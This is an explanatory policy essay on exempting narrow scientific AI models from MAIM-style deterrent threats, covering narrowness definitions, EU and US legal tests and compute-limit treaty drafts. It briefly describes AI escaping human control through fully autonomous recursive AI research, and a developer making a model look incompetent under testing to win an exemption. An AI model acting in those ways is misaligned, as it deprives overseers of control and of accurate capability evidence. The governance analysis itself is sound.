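# Exempting narrow scientific AI systems from deterrent threats

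## Deterrent threats against AI projects, and what an exemption would mean

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if it seems likely to give that rival decisive power or to escape human control. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, set out the idea in March 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, is about AI that would far exceed human experts at almost every intellectual task.

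Most AI in science, by contrast, does one kind of work, such as predicting how a protein folds, what next week's weather will be, or which new crystals will be stable. Much of this work has obvious civilian value. But these models also need chips and data centres, and a government that is nervous about a rival's computing may not check what each machine is doing. The proposal is therefore to exempt narrow scientific systems from the threats. States would make it known, individually or by agreement, that they will not sabotage or attack them. Whether that is wise depends first on what the threats are for.

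### How the deterrent works

The reasoning behind MAIM is that a state building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps or loses control of the system. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that keeps control can undermine its rivals' security, and one that loses control endangers every state, including itself. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before anyone knows which will happen.

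A superintelligence under firm control would be dangerous partly because of the weapons it could help a state build. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, mention missile defences, new kinds of drone and highly destructive cyberweapons. Missile defences matter because nuclear peace rests on each side's ability to strike back, and a good enough shield would take that ability away from one of them. But Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on the pace of development than on any single weapon. The state with the superintelligence could develop and field one breakthrough after another while everyone else was still studying the first. They add that promises of peaceful use would not help much, since an American promise would hardly reassure Russia.

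They most want to deter what they call intelligence recursion, meaning "fully autonomous AI research and development" rather than research in which people use AI as an assistant. Hendrycks gave a rough picture of it in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). A company with some 200 researchers builds an AI that does AI research as well as they do, then runs 100,000 copies of it, each at a hundred times human speed. The copies build better successors, and so on. Recursion matters to the argument because it could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival can close, and because the people nominally in charge would be supervising very little of it. Critics have asked whether rivals would have time to react. One of them, David Abecassis, thinks recursion could run its course in days or weeks; Hendrycks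 and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, to learn what a rival is building and where. The next step is covert sabotage, for instance by insiders or hackers who quietly spoil a model during training. States would then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants, and only after that to physical strikes on the data centre itself. In the interview, Hendrycks called such strikes "pretty needless" because cutting the power would be enough. He also wanted data centres built away from cities, so that an attack on one would not cut off a population's power.

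Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, and an attack is plain to everyone. Under MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja stress, states act in advance, whenever they perceive a project as an imminent threat. They base that judgement on whatever evidence their spies have collected. This matters for any exemption, because a harmless protein laboratory could still be targeted if it looks dangerous to another government that sees little of its work and has strong reasons to be suspicious.

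### Training, running, and the passage on acceptable use

Training is the stage at which developers adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, against a large body of data until its outputs are good enough. Running the finished model means feeding new inputs through those fixed weights. A single use takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training took, though a service with millions of users still needs a great deal of hardware. Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days of continuous operation.

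*Superintelligence Strategy* discusses what states should spare from sabotage in only one short passage, headed "Distinguish Between Destabilizing AI Projects and Acceptable Use". The difference between training and running AI systems helps in reading it. The paper argues that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand transparency from their rivals, such as inspections, so that they don't have to rely on espionage alone to decide whether sabotage is justified. States that coordinate in this way can lower the risk of hitting data centres that only run AI services for consumers. The paper's model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory.

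The passage does not mention scientific models, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose no exemption for them. Their example does not cover science without further argument. A data centre that serves a chatbot to the public runs an existing model, whereas a scientific group usually has to train its own, and training is what worries rivals. The consumer services are also safe because they are inspected, not because of their label. An advocate of exemption can fairly say that the paper accepts the principle that a deterrent should have a limit and that rivals should be able to see where it lies, but the advocate has to make the rest of the case.

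### Why a threat needs an assurance

The principle is much older than AI. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries an unspoken second half, "And if you stop I won't." A threat is meant to give someone a choice, and a person who expects to be shot either way doesn't have one. Schelling sometimes used the vague prospect of his anger to keep his children in order, and it was starting to work on one of them when another undercut the threat by pointing out that "Daddy's mad already." *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the book's opening chapter, states the same idea as a rule. The pain has to seem contingent on what the victim does, and the victim may need to know what is not being demanded of him as well as what is.

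Where both sides fear surprise attack, failing to assure an enemy that restraint will spare him weakens the threat and can encourage the act it was meant to deter. Schelling wrote that an enemy who believes we will attack anyway has more incentive to do what we hoped to deter, and to do it sooner. A government that expected its rivals to wreck its data centres whatever it did would have good reason to hurry, bury its machines and stop answering questions about them. This risk is greater under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence, because MAIM's attacks come before the offence is complete.

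Schelling gives no formula here, but a simple one follows from the point. Let S be the value to a state of the AI work it keeps if it holds back, such as science and ordinary services, and let V be the additional value of the forbidden project. Let p be the chance of an attack if the state goes ahead, and q the chance if it holds back. Suppose an attack destroys all of this value. Holding back is then worth (1 − q)S, and going ahead is worth (1 − p)(S + V). If the state thinks an attack is equally likely either way (q = p), going ahead is always worth more. If it completely trusts the assurance that it won't be attacked for holding back (q = 0), holding back is worth more whenever p is greater than V/(S + V). The chance of an attack must therefore exceed one half if V equals S, and three quarters if V is three times S.

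The same formula shows why an objection to MAIM from Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues has force. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they argue that halting one's AI programme is about as bad as having it sabotaged, since either way one loses the programme. In the formula, this means S is zero, and then no threat short of certainty deters anybody. Sparing scientific work would make S larger, but probably not large enough on its own, because a government that believes AI will bring it dominance over other states may value that far above its weather forecasts. Hendrycks and Khoja instead answer that the threats are useful even against a state that presses on, since it must spend heavily on protecting its project, and everyone else can infer its intentions from its refusal to talk.

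This calculation assumes that a state that goes ahead with a forbidden project also puts its scientific work at risk. If its rivals have promised never to touch scientific systems, whatever else happens, the state risks only the forbidden project and what it spent on it. Advocates of exemption therefore have to accept that an unconditional promise weakens the threat somewhat. An exemption conditional on restraint elsewhere does more for deterrence, but less for science. The two are easy to confuse, and a misunderstanding about which one a state had offered would cause trouble later.

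Making the assurance believable is hard in any case. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that even severe and credible threats can fail when the target does not believe it can escape the punishment by complying. He studies the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme and finds that assurance helped. The case is relevant here because Hendrycks and Khoja use American action against the same programme as their analogy for MAIM. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book on coercion, describes what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make its threats more credible and severe also make its assurances harder to believe. A state that has planted malicious code in its rival's data centres, for example, has made its threat very credible, but it has also given the rival a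 good reason to doubt that complying will keep those data centres running.

Hostile states could give each other an assurance that scientific AI is exempt from their threats, because it would not require goodwill. It would be a coercive assurance, which the Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes from the general kind of reassurance by which states come to seem less threatening to each other. A state that gives a coercive assurance still makes a threat and wants its target to believe the threat, but adds that the harm depends on what the target does.

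An exemption could take two forms. In the first, a state might announce that it will not attack certain systems. This assurance needs no negotiation or common definition, and the state can withdraw it overnight. It gains credibility slowly, as Schelling says deterrence does in general, because each year in which the rival complies and no attack comes confirms the promise a little. In the second, two or more states agree on what counts as exempt, what the owner must show to claim the exemption, and what follows if the claim is false. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar distinction within MAIM, whose minimal forms need no treaty and whose more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The form of the exemption affects how precisely the exempt class must be defined. A government can announce a loose description and interpret it as it likes, but a rival that intends to rely on the description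 will want to know exactly what it covers.

### The argument for exemption

The case for sparing narrow scientific systems then runs as follows.

  1. Deterrent threats are aimed at projects that could bring one state a decisive advantage or lead to a loss of control.

  2. Narrow systems form an identifiable class.

  3. Systems in that class cannot themselves cause harm of that order.

  4. They neither need frontier general-purpose models (the most capable of those that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models) nor help to advance them.

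  5. A rival can tell them apart from the projects that the threats concern.

If all five hold, the threatening state gives up very little by exempting these systems, because it had no good reason to attack them. The exemption also lowers the chance of a mistaken attack and gives the rival a reason to hold back, since doing so lets it keep the exempt systems.

The premises can fail separately. A legal definition of a narrow system might be clear but impossible for a foreign intelligence service to apply without access to the developer's site. A model might be harmless in its own field but still give cover to something else if its developers had to train a large language model first to build it. A system might also pass every test of narrowness and still be dangerous because of the one thing it does.

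### Are the threats aimed only at decisive advantage?

MAIM as proposed already largely exempts narrow scientific AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie their threats to especially risky routes such as recursion. They reject "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level in all areas) as a threshold because the term has too little content to guide anyone. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks expected states to keep competing over robotics, AI chips and drones, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did after both had given up hope of a nuclear monopoly. Threats that don't cover drones shouldn't cover a climate model either.

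But these are the views of the people who proposed the policy. Hendrycks said in the same conversation that he was describing where the world might arrive later and was not claiming that China thought in these terms. An exemption from MAIM depends on governments aiming their threats as narrowly as the paper proposes.

Rival states might not exempt narrow scientific AI from their threats, because science also shifts the balance of power, though slowly. A country that is ahead in predicting materials may have better batteries and armour in ten years, and one that is ahead in biology may have a healthier and richer population to tax. Hendrycks and Khoja may unintentionally strengthen this worry. The advantage they fear most is the ability to produce breakthroughs faster than anyone else, and scientific AI is meant to speed up breakthroughs. A suspicious government could therefore see a large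 national programme of such models as a slower version of the same danger.

Their answer has to be the speed of the change, which is reasonable. They say that most military inequalities are "costly but bearable", but that a state could not bear a rival's sole possession of superintelligence. A state that is falling behind gradually can copy, buy, steal, find allies or spend more, all of which are less risky than attacking a nuclear power's data centres. Gradual gains are also hard to deter with threats, because it is hard to say when a lead in battery chemistry, for example, becomes intolerable. Schelling describes this problem in his account of salami tactics. When no sharp break divides a small trespass from a large one, an intruder can advance by degrees without ever presenting the dramatic challenge that would trigger a response.

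This reply is weaker for a state that has no means of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' development or stealing their best models. They are writing about superintelligence, but a country in that position also has less reason than China or the United States to tolerate slower losses.

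Governments also sabotage one another for reasons that have nothing to do with superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that a military cyber command needs little reason to prepare attacks on AI data centres, and that its mandate includes spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. An exemption from deterrent threats would not change this. An exempt materials laboratory would still have to expect foreign intruders on its network, and if it suffered damage, its government would have to work out whether the attacker had broken the exemption or was carrying out routine sabotage.

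The first premise is sound as an account of MAIM but less certain as a forecast of what governments will do. Even where it is sound, it protects narrow systems less than their advocates might hope, because the protection depends on a project's consequences, not its breadth. Hendrycks's interviewer suggested that a system superhuman only at cyberattack or at making biological weapons would be enough to set off MAIM. Hendrycks said that it would depend. He thought biological capability would not necessarily give one superpower a motive to sabotage another, because such weapons are "poor man's atom bombs", more useful to terrorists than to a state that already has nuclear weapons, and superpowers share an interest in keeping them from spreading. He thought some form of cyber capability might be a motive. His example of something more destabilizing was AI that lets one side find the other's nuclear-armed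 submarines. Such a system would need no general intelligence and might be as narrow as a weather model, but it would threaten the weapons on which nuclear deterrence rests.

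## What makes an AI system narrow

The proposed exemption is for narrow systems, though the submarine-finder shows that being narrow isn't enough to make a system fit for exemption. The argument's second premise requires two governments that are suspicious of each other to agree on which systems are narrow. They could measure a system's breadth by the tasks it performs, the data used to build it, the outputs it produces, how independently of human control it operates, or what it could do after further training. Six examples show where these measures agree and disagree.

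  * A weather forecaster takes the present state of the atmosphere and predicts its state over the following days.
  * A protein-structure predictor, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, takes the sequence of building blocks in a protein and predicts the shape into which it folds.
  * A genome model learns to predict the next letter in long stretches of DNA, and can then score existing stretches or write new ones.
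  * A cell-biology model built on a language model starts as a model of ordinary text, which biologists then train further on measurements of gene activity written out as words.
  * A research agent is a language model that plans an investigation and calls scientific tools, such as databases and simulators, to carry it out.
  * A chip-design system works out where to place the components of a new processor.

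### Five measures, and what an inspector would need for each

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building superintelligence, the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes narrow AI as AI that people deliberately train for one task or a small set of tasks and must retrain for anything else. The weather forecaster and AlphaFold fit this description easily, but to judge narrowness by counting tasks, somebody has to decide what counts as one. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023), Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin looked for task lists that European officials could use, and the candidates differed enormously. O*NET, an American database of occupations, has one list of about 19,500 tasks and another of some 300 broader activities. On the long list, recommending an economic policy and advising on one are separate tasks. A forecaster that predicts rain, wind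 and temperature could likewise have one task or three, and a government that wanted to reject a rival's claim that its forecaster is narrow would count three.

How well a system does its tasks matters too. As Uuk and colleagues point out, a crude autocomplete program could in theory write the rest of a complicated report, but would do it badly. An inspector would therefore need access to a working copy of the model and an agreed set of tests with pass marks. Good results would prove that the model has an ability, but bad results would be weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a developer who wants the exemption has a reason to make the model look incompetent.

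An inspector also cannot judge whether a model is narrow just from what its developers trained it to do. Some people call language models narrow because their basic training consists of predicting words. Aguirre thinks this is misleading, since predicting text well requires many different abilities. The genome model raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Its training has one objective, but biologists also use such models for tasks they were not specifically trained for, such as estimating whether a mutation is harmful.

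Aguirre also distinguishes narrow from general-purpose AI by its predictability. A chess program makes moves that nobody foresaw, but it never does anything except play chess. People can likewise predict a narrow system's scope and behaviour, though not its results. With general-purpose AI, they can't reliably predict any of the three. This distinction is closer to a rival's concern that the system might turn out to do something else. But predictability depends on who is predicting. The developers of a genome model may be confident about its limits because of years of experiments that a foreign government has never seen.

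Defining narrowness by training data avoids having to count tasks. The weather forecaster learns from weather records and AlphaFold from proteins, whereas a language model learns from a large part of everything people have written. The cell-biology model would count as general on this measure, because it was trained mostly on ordinary text. The genome model could count as either narrow or general, since its data may come from every branch of life but are all of one kind. An inspector would need the data or a trustworthy sample, and some proof that the chips had trained on nothing else. Owners would resist, because a rival with access to data such as a national collection of human genomes would learn much more than whether the model was narrow.

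Outputs are much easier to check. The forecaster produces numbers on a map grid, AlphaFold produces the positions of atoms, and the chip-design system produces a layout. An inspector could confirm the type of output from the last layer of the network and a few trial runs, without seeing the data. However, a very limited kind of output can still have serious uses. The genome model produces only sequences of four letters, but these could encode a harmless enzyme or part of a virus.

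Autonomy depends largely on the software around a model, which determines what tools the model can call, how many steps it can take and whether a person must approve them. An inspector would need to check that software and its usage logs repeatedly, because engineers can change the software within hours. Autonomy is also a poor guide to breadth. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre lists self-driving cars as strongly autonomous but not strongly general.

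The remaining measure is what a system could do after further training, or even with different instructions. Uuk and colleagues call this adaptability, and give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on a customised version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Although the product had only one purpose, players could still use GPT-3's other abilities with the right prompts.

To test adaptability properly, an inspector would need a copy of the weights, a supply of chips, and time to try retraining the model for another purpose. Both governments would also have to agree on how much retraining to allow. With unlimited resources, an engineer could turn almost any large network into something new, so a definition without a limit would exempt almost nothing. A failed attempt would not be conclusive, because some abilities have appeared in language models only after developers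 made the models larger. Uuk and colleagues therefore caution that failing to observe such abilities does not prove a system is fixed-purpose. Owners would resist this test more than any other because it means handing over the model, even though adaptability is probably what worries a rival most.

### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre separates acceptable AI from the kind he wants to prevent by three properties rather than by narrowness alone: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to take on new tasks), and intelligence (competence at whatever the system does). The danger lies where all three are high, a combination he thinks only humans have at present. AI that had it could replace people wholesale, which is why he reads AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence".

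*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, calls systems outside this danger zone "Tool AI". The least worrying systems have only one of the three properties. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is very capable at one game. Systems with two are more useful and riskier. Under the regulations proposed in the appendixes, a system strong in one property needs no permission for training, a system strong in two must be on a national register, and a system strong in all three needs official approval before training begins. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, and the same is probably true of the weather forecaster and the chip-design system.

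The research agent is harder to classify, because it is only as capable as the language model inside it. Aguirre counted OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence, but not its earlier model GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4 with o3 would therefore move the agent up a tier, even if its tools, purpose and name stayed the same. If the agent could also carry out long investigations without supervision, it would be in the danger zone.

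Tool AI is a much broader category than narrow AI. It includes general systems at about human level, if people keep meaningful control of them. If such a system acts on its own, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes mathematical proof will eventually provide that reason, but he says engineers can now prove only simple properties of quite short programs. A state that promised to spare all Tool AI would therefore spare many general-purpose assistants based on guarantees that their makers mostly can't give yet.

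He also favours composite systems, which combine several limited components into a whole that is general and capable but still under control. This is a reasonable way to build useful AI, but if each component qualified for an exemption separately, a state could assemble a destabilizing project entirely from exempt parts. The exemption would therefore have to apply to complete systems, including any other models and tools they call.

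Aguirre warns that a tool can still be unsafe, though it isn't inherently so, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The submarine-finder would be like the chainsaw, because its owner would fully control it, and a rival would fear it for that reason. Aguirre is mainly worried about AI that escapes human control, which is only one of the two dangers behind MAIM.

Aguirre favors narrow systems most directly in his proposals on liability. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm however careful it was. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full sum from any one of those responsible. Aguirre would apply both to makers of AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous, but would provide "safe harbors" in which a victim in the United States would normally have to prove fault, as under the ordinary rule. One safe harbor covers AI with "a fixed and quite limited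 scope of tasks and operations" for which its makers specifically designed and trained it. Others cover AI that is weak, AI that is passive, models below a compute limit, and systems with a guarantee of safety. To qualify for most of them, a developer would submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) to a public agency or an accredited auditor for approval.

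An exemption from deterrent threats could borrow two features of this design. Whoever claims the privilege bears the burden of proof, and a failed claim only returns the developer to the ordinary rules. Likewise, a scientific project that failed to qualify for exemption need not become a target, because its rivals would judge it on the evidence, as they would any other project. The auditor is harder to borrow. American developers share a government that can accredit one, but the United States and China would have to create an auditor that both trusted. The definition also has a gap. Aguirre counts AI as passive only if it stays so "even under modest modification", but he attaches no such condition to narrow AI, so a model that its owner could easily broaden might still qualify.

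### Two legal definitions of generality

Lawmakers have defined general models instead of narrow ones. The European Union's AI Act covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it intends to apply this definition, though they do not bind the courts. The Commission decided that a precise list of capabilities was not feasible, so it presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can produce images or video from text. Language matters here because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

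The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models exclude, for example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically to model weather or physical systems. It has ten times the threshold compute, but it generates no language, images or video. If it can do only a narrow set of tasks well, that confirms its exclusion. The Commission also excludes a speech transcriber trained with the same compute. The transcriber meets both parts of the test because it produces text, but it can only transcribe. A model that fails the test can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually general. The final decision therefore rests on breadth, and the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), objected that "significant generality" still has no definition.

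How the rules treat the cell-biology model depends on who did the further training. If the company that made the language model also does the biological training, the Commission regards the result as a later stage of the same model. If another group does it, that group becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a language model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^24 FLOP. This is a sensible way to decide who must meet the regulatory requirements, but a foreign inspector would care about what the model can do, regardless of who last trained it.

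The Commission wrote its test for companies that estimate their own compute and report it to a regulator, which can fine them if they don't. Rival governments have no such power over each other. The Act's definition also leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This exclusion is reasonable in a law about products, but those are exactly the models that would concern a government worried about a rival's superintelligence.

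*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) proposes strict liability for the makers of the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Aguirre and concerned with extreme risks from AI, published the proposal in July 2026 with a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. To count as a frontier model under the bill, a model must be able to perform tasks across at least two domains of human cognitive activity, such as language, reasoning, analysis or planning. It must also be capable of causing catastrophic harm, for instance a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of property damage within a year. The bill applies only to developers above a compute threshold, provisionally 10^26 FLOP.

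These domains are kinds of thinking rather than subjects, so a system that knew only chemistry would span two of them if it could read papers and plan experiments. The bill also counts abilities that a model gains through later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of data), so it would probably treat the cell-biology model as broad even if its makers meant it only for biology. The bill is less clear about the genome model. Predicting the effect of a mutation might count as analysis, but writing new DNA does not clearly fit any listed domain, and the list is open-ended. If a court found that the model spanned only one domain, the bill would not cover it, however dangerous its output was.

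Tsalidis adds an exclusion for models "designed and deployed exclusively for a single, well-defined task" in a constrained setting. Copying this wording into a scientific exemption would create two problems. First, it refers to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines, while the rest of the definition refers to a "frontier AI model". A judge could probably resolve this inconsistency, but two hostile governments might not. Second, the exclusion depends on what the developer designed the model for and how it is currently used, so it would exempt a model that could do much more than its one task.

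### Where the definitions disagree

The table shows how each definition would most naturally classify the six systems. The two legal columns cover only breadth, not the bill's conditions on harm and the developer's compute. They are based on the assumption that the language models involved exceed the Commission's threshold.

| System | Tasks | Training data | Outputs | Autonomy | After further training | European Commission | Tsalidis |
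|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecaster | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Low | Narrow | Outside | Outside |
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Low | Wider, within biology | Outside | Outside |
| Genome model | Disputed | Broad, within biology | Narrow | Low | Wider, within biology | Outside | Unclear |
| Cell-biology model on a language model | Disputed | General | General | Low | General | Unclear | Inside |
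| Research agent | General | General | General | High | General | Inside | Inside |
| Chip-design system | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Low | Narrow | Outside | Outside |

The research agent is general under every definition. It may work only on chemistry, but that limit comes from its instructions, as it did with AI Dungeon. The cell-biology model's status under the European guidelines is uncertain because, like the speech transcriber, it may have become competent at only one thing. That depends on how much of the original language model's ability remains after the biological training, which nobody could tell from a description of the model's purpose.

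European law is inconsistent about the genome model. The Act's preamble states that models with at least a billion parameters (weights), trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, should count as significantly general. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data, such as the next letter of a sequence. A large genome model fits this description, but the Commission's test excludes it because DNA is not language. Aguirre and the Commission also disagree about other systems. Aguirre lists image generators among systems without strong generality, while the Commission accepts that they may be general-purpose. He counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned several games without being given the rules, as general, but the Commission excludes models that only play chess or video games.

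A system can be narrow on all these measures and still contribute to AI development. The chip-design system does, because it helps to make the processors on which developers train other AI systems. Aguirre cites engineers' use of computers to design better computers as a close analogy for AI that improves AI. A state that exempted chip design because it is narrow would be protecting a small contribution to the feedback loop that MAIM is mainly meant to prevent.

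The term "foundation model" does not settle any of these cases. It refers to a model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses, but the data and uses may all fall within a single science. A weather foundation model might be adapted to predict ocean waves or air pollution, and a genome foundation model might serve dozens of laboratories, though neither could write a sentence. The language model that the research agent runs on is also a foundation model. An inspector who treated the term as a warning would suspect harmless forecasters. Trusting a qualifier such as "weather" or "protein" would also be a mistake, because the owner chooses the label.

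### Drawing a line through a matter of degree

Aguirre describes his own categories as points along continuous spectra, but a line between narrow and general systems could still hold, because useful lines often divide continuous quantities. Blood alcohol varies smoothly, and the legal limit for drivers still works, partly because a driver who is close to it gives up little by drinking less. A line can also work because very few cases lie near it. It fails when many valuable cases do, because every owner then has a reason to dispute it and, as Uuk and colleagues warn of numerical thresholds, developers may adjust their systems to escape scrutiny.

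Of the six systems, only the genome model and the cell-biology model are hard to classify. The genome model is hard to classify mainly when narrowness is measured by the number of tasks a system can do. Measured by adaptability, it is clearly narrow, because teaching it to write software or plan research would probably take about as much training as building a language model from scratch. The cell-biology model is close to the line between narrow and general. It has the same network as a general-purpose model and some of the same abilities, and a modest amount of training might restore others.

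States could therefore exempt a system only if it is not derived from a general-purpose language model and its outputs belong to its scientific field. This would be much less demanding for an owner than a retraining experiment. An inspector would check the form of the outputs, the training records, and whether the weights resemble those of a known language model. Comparing weights is fairly easy when the original model is public but useless when it is secret, so the records would have to show that training started from scratch.

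The cell-biology model would lose its protection under this rule. If a network that biologists trained from scratch did nearly as well, the model's owners could switch to one and qualify. If it did much worse, they could accept closer inspection or continue without the exemption, facing the same risk as before it existed. That risk might be slightly greater, because publishing a class of protected systems draws attention to those left out. The loss of protection is tolerable for one model, but it would matter much more if most scientific AI came to be built on language models, since the exemption would then protect only the systems that scientists were leaving behind.

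## How training-compute limits treat scientific models

Most people who draft treaties against superintelligence limit training compute rather than try to define a narrow system. Whether a scientific model is allowed therefore depends on how much computation its developers used to train it, unless the treaty makes an exception. Under the most detailed of these drafts, a project that exceeds the limit without an exception can be subject to the use of force.

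### Why drafters count arithmetic

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most regulate models above some amount of training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Compute is also easier to police than software because it comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain. Inspectors can find and count the chips, and governments can withhold them.

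Developers know roughly how much compute a model's training will use before they begin. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a small unit of data, such as a fragment of a word or an amino acid in a protein. The Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^23 operations (FLOP).

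Nobody can measure a model's capability before it is trained. The campaign group PauseAI would regulate models that are expected to be more capable than GPT-4, but it concedes that this is hard to predict. Testing a finished model comes too late to prevent a dangerous one from being built, and the tests are immature. According to Scholefield and colleagues, rewording the prompts can change the results significantly, and the UK's AI Security Institute says that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Limits could instead be based on parameter counts or the quality of training data, but parameter counts are harder to monitor than compute, and there is no standard way to measure data quality.

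The weakness of a compute limit is that nobody knows where to set it. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare, regulation starts at 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil), 10^23 (Bilge), 10^24 (Trager and colleagues) or 10^25 (PauseAI). The choice affects which scientific models are regulated. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by a research institute that tracks AI trends, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. The few with a compute figure took between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP to train. A limit of 10^25 would cover none of those, but a limit of 10^21 would cover models that academic groups routinely train.

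### The MIRI draft

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The proposed coalition, led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

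Their draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report it in advance, disclose the code, and let officials examine the data under supervision. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then each approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

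These numbers are small by the AI industry's standards. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory has. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger from current methods, to leave a margin for better methods.

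Monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list. The list is meant to expose forbidden research, since a new algorithm in a developer's training code would be evidence that someone had been working on one. It would work better for language models, most of which share a few well-understood designs, than for biology, where Epoch AI found a long tail of different architectures. Biologists would often have to wait for officials to approve a design. The officials would have some reason to be careful, because many biological models borrow their designs from language models, and an improvement made for biology could also be used in language models.

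A technical body set up by the coalition can authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe. A carve-out can allow a supervised run above 10^24, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve runs in the monitored range. The United States and China can each veto any carve-out. The draft has no test for what counts as safe, so the two governments would still have to argue, one application at a time, about what makes a system narrow.

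The examples do not include science in general. A different article permits and encourages research for specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. But this permission does not raise the compute limit, so a drug-discovery group would still need a carve-out for a training run above it.

### Why a carve-out works as an exemption

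The draft authorises "Protective Actions" against any state or other actor, inside or outside the coalition, if there is credible evidence that it is breaking the rules in pursuit of superintelligence. These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. They are a last resort and must be necessary and proportionate. The coalition's executive council reviews each one, and the other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action. Treaties usually leave such threats implicit, but Scher and colleagues write theirs down because they regard deterrence as central to whether the agreement works.

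A definition elsewhere in the text extends this threat to science by stating that unauthorised AI development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Suppose a Chinese institute trains a protein model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without an exemption. The American government could presume that the institute was pursuing superintelligence, without showing that the model could do anything except design proteins. It would only have to argue that force was necessary and proportionate. That argument should be hard to win for a protein model, but the institute would be relying on the American government to judge what was proportionate.

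With a carve-out, the same run is lawful and the presumption does not arise. This is a stronger assurance than a unilateral promise, because the government most likely to attack has had the chance to veto the carve-out and has let it stand. But the assurance depends on that government's consent, and a state that wanted to slow its rival's biology research could block the application instead of resorting to sabotage. In an emergency, the director-general can also change the compute limits immediately for up to thirty days, so a project that complied with the rules when it started could later breach them. Countries outside the coalition are worse off because the draft reserves supervised AI work for members.

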